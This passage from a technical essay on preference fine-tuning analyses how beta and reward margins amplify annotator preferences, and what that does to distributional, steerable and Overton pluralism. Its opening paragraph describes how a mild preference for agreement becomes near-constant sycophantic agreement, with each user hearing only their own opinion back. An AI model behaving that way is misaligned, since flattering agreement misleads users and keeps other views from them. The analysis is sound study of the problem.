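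The study doesn't isolate the effect of a margin, but the arithmetic from the start of this section applies. If 60% of annotators prefer the answer that agrees with the user, and the reference model is neutral, then at β = 0.1 the policy agrees 98% of the time, so a mild human preference for agreement becomes near-constant agreement. Standard measures of pluralism can miss this. Because each user gets their own opinion back, the answers across all users may match the population's views almost perfectly, even though no user has read a view they didn't already hold.

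### Where a wide gap does harm

For distributional pluralism, an inflated gap is always a defect because the goal is to preserve the ratio between the answers. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the ratio is right only if h/β equals the calibrated gap.

A steerable model has to respond when users say what they want. Someone who adds "I only have a minute" to the necklace question has written a different prompt, on which nine people in ten might choose the short answer. Widening the reward gap on that prompt doesn't harm the user, but a default favoring the long answer could be too strong for the request to overcome. Suppose the added sentence shifts the log-odds by 5 towards the short answer. At β = 0.1 without a margin, the long answer starts with a lead of 4.1, so the user usually gets the short one. With a margin of 1, the lead is 7.3, and the model still gives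 the long answer about ten times as often as the short one. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a margin could matter even after β has made the minority's answer rare. One solution is to keep a set of calibrated reward models, each with its own policy, and, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, let the user's stated preference select one. The same set could also supply answers in proportion to its weights, or several viewpoints for a single reply.

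Overton pluralism depends much more on which answer wins than on its margin. If eight in ten annotators prefer a long answer that presents both sides of a moral question to one that takes a side, then at β = 0.1 the policy chooses the balanced answer by about a million to one, and nearly every user reads both views. If six in ten prefer the one-sided answer because it takes their side, the same mechanism nearly eliminates the balanced one. Balance also works only for disagreements that one text can contain, such as gold versus silver, and not for disagreements about length, because an answer can't be both 53 and 356 words long.
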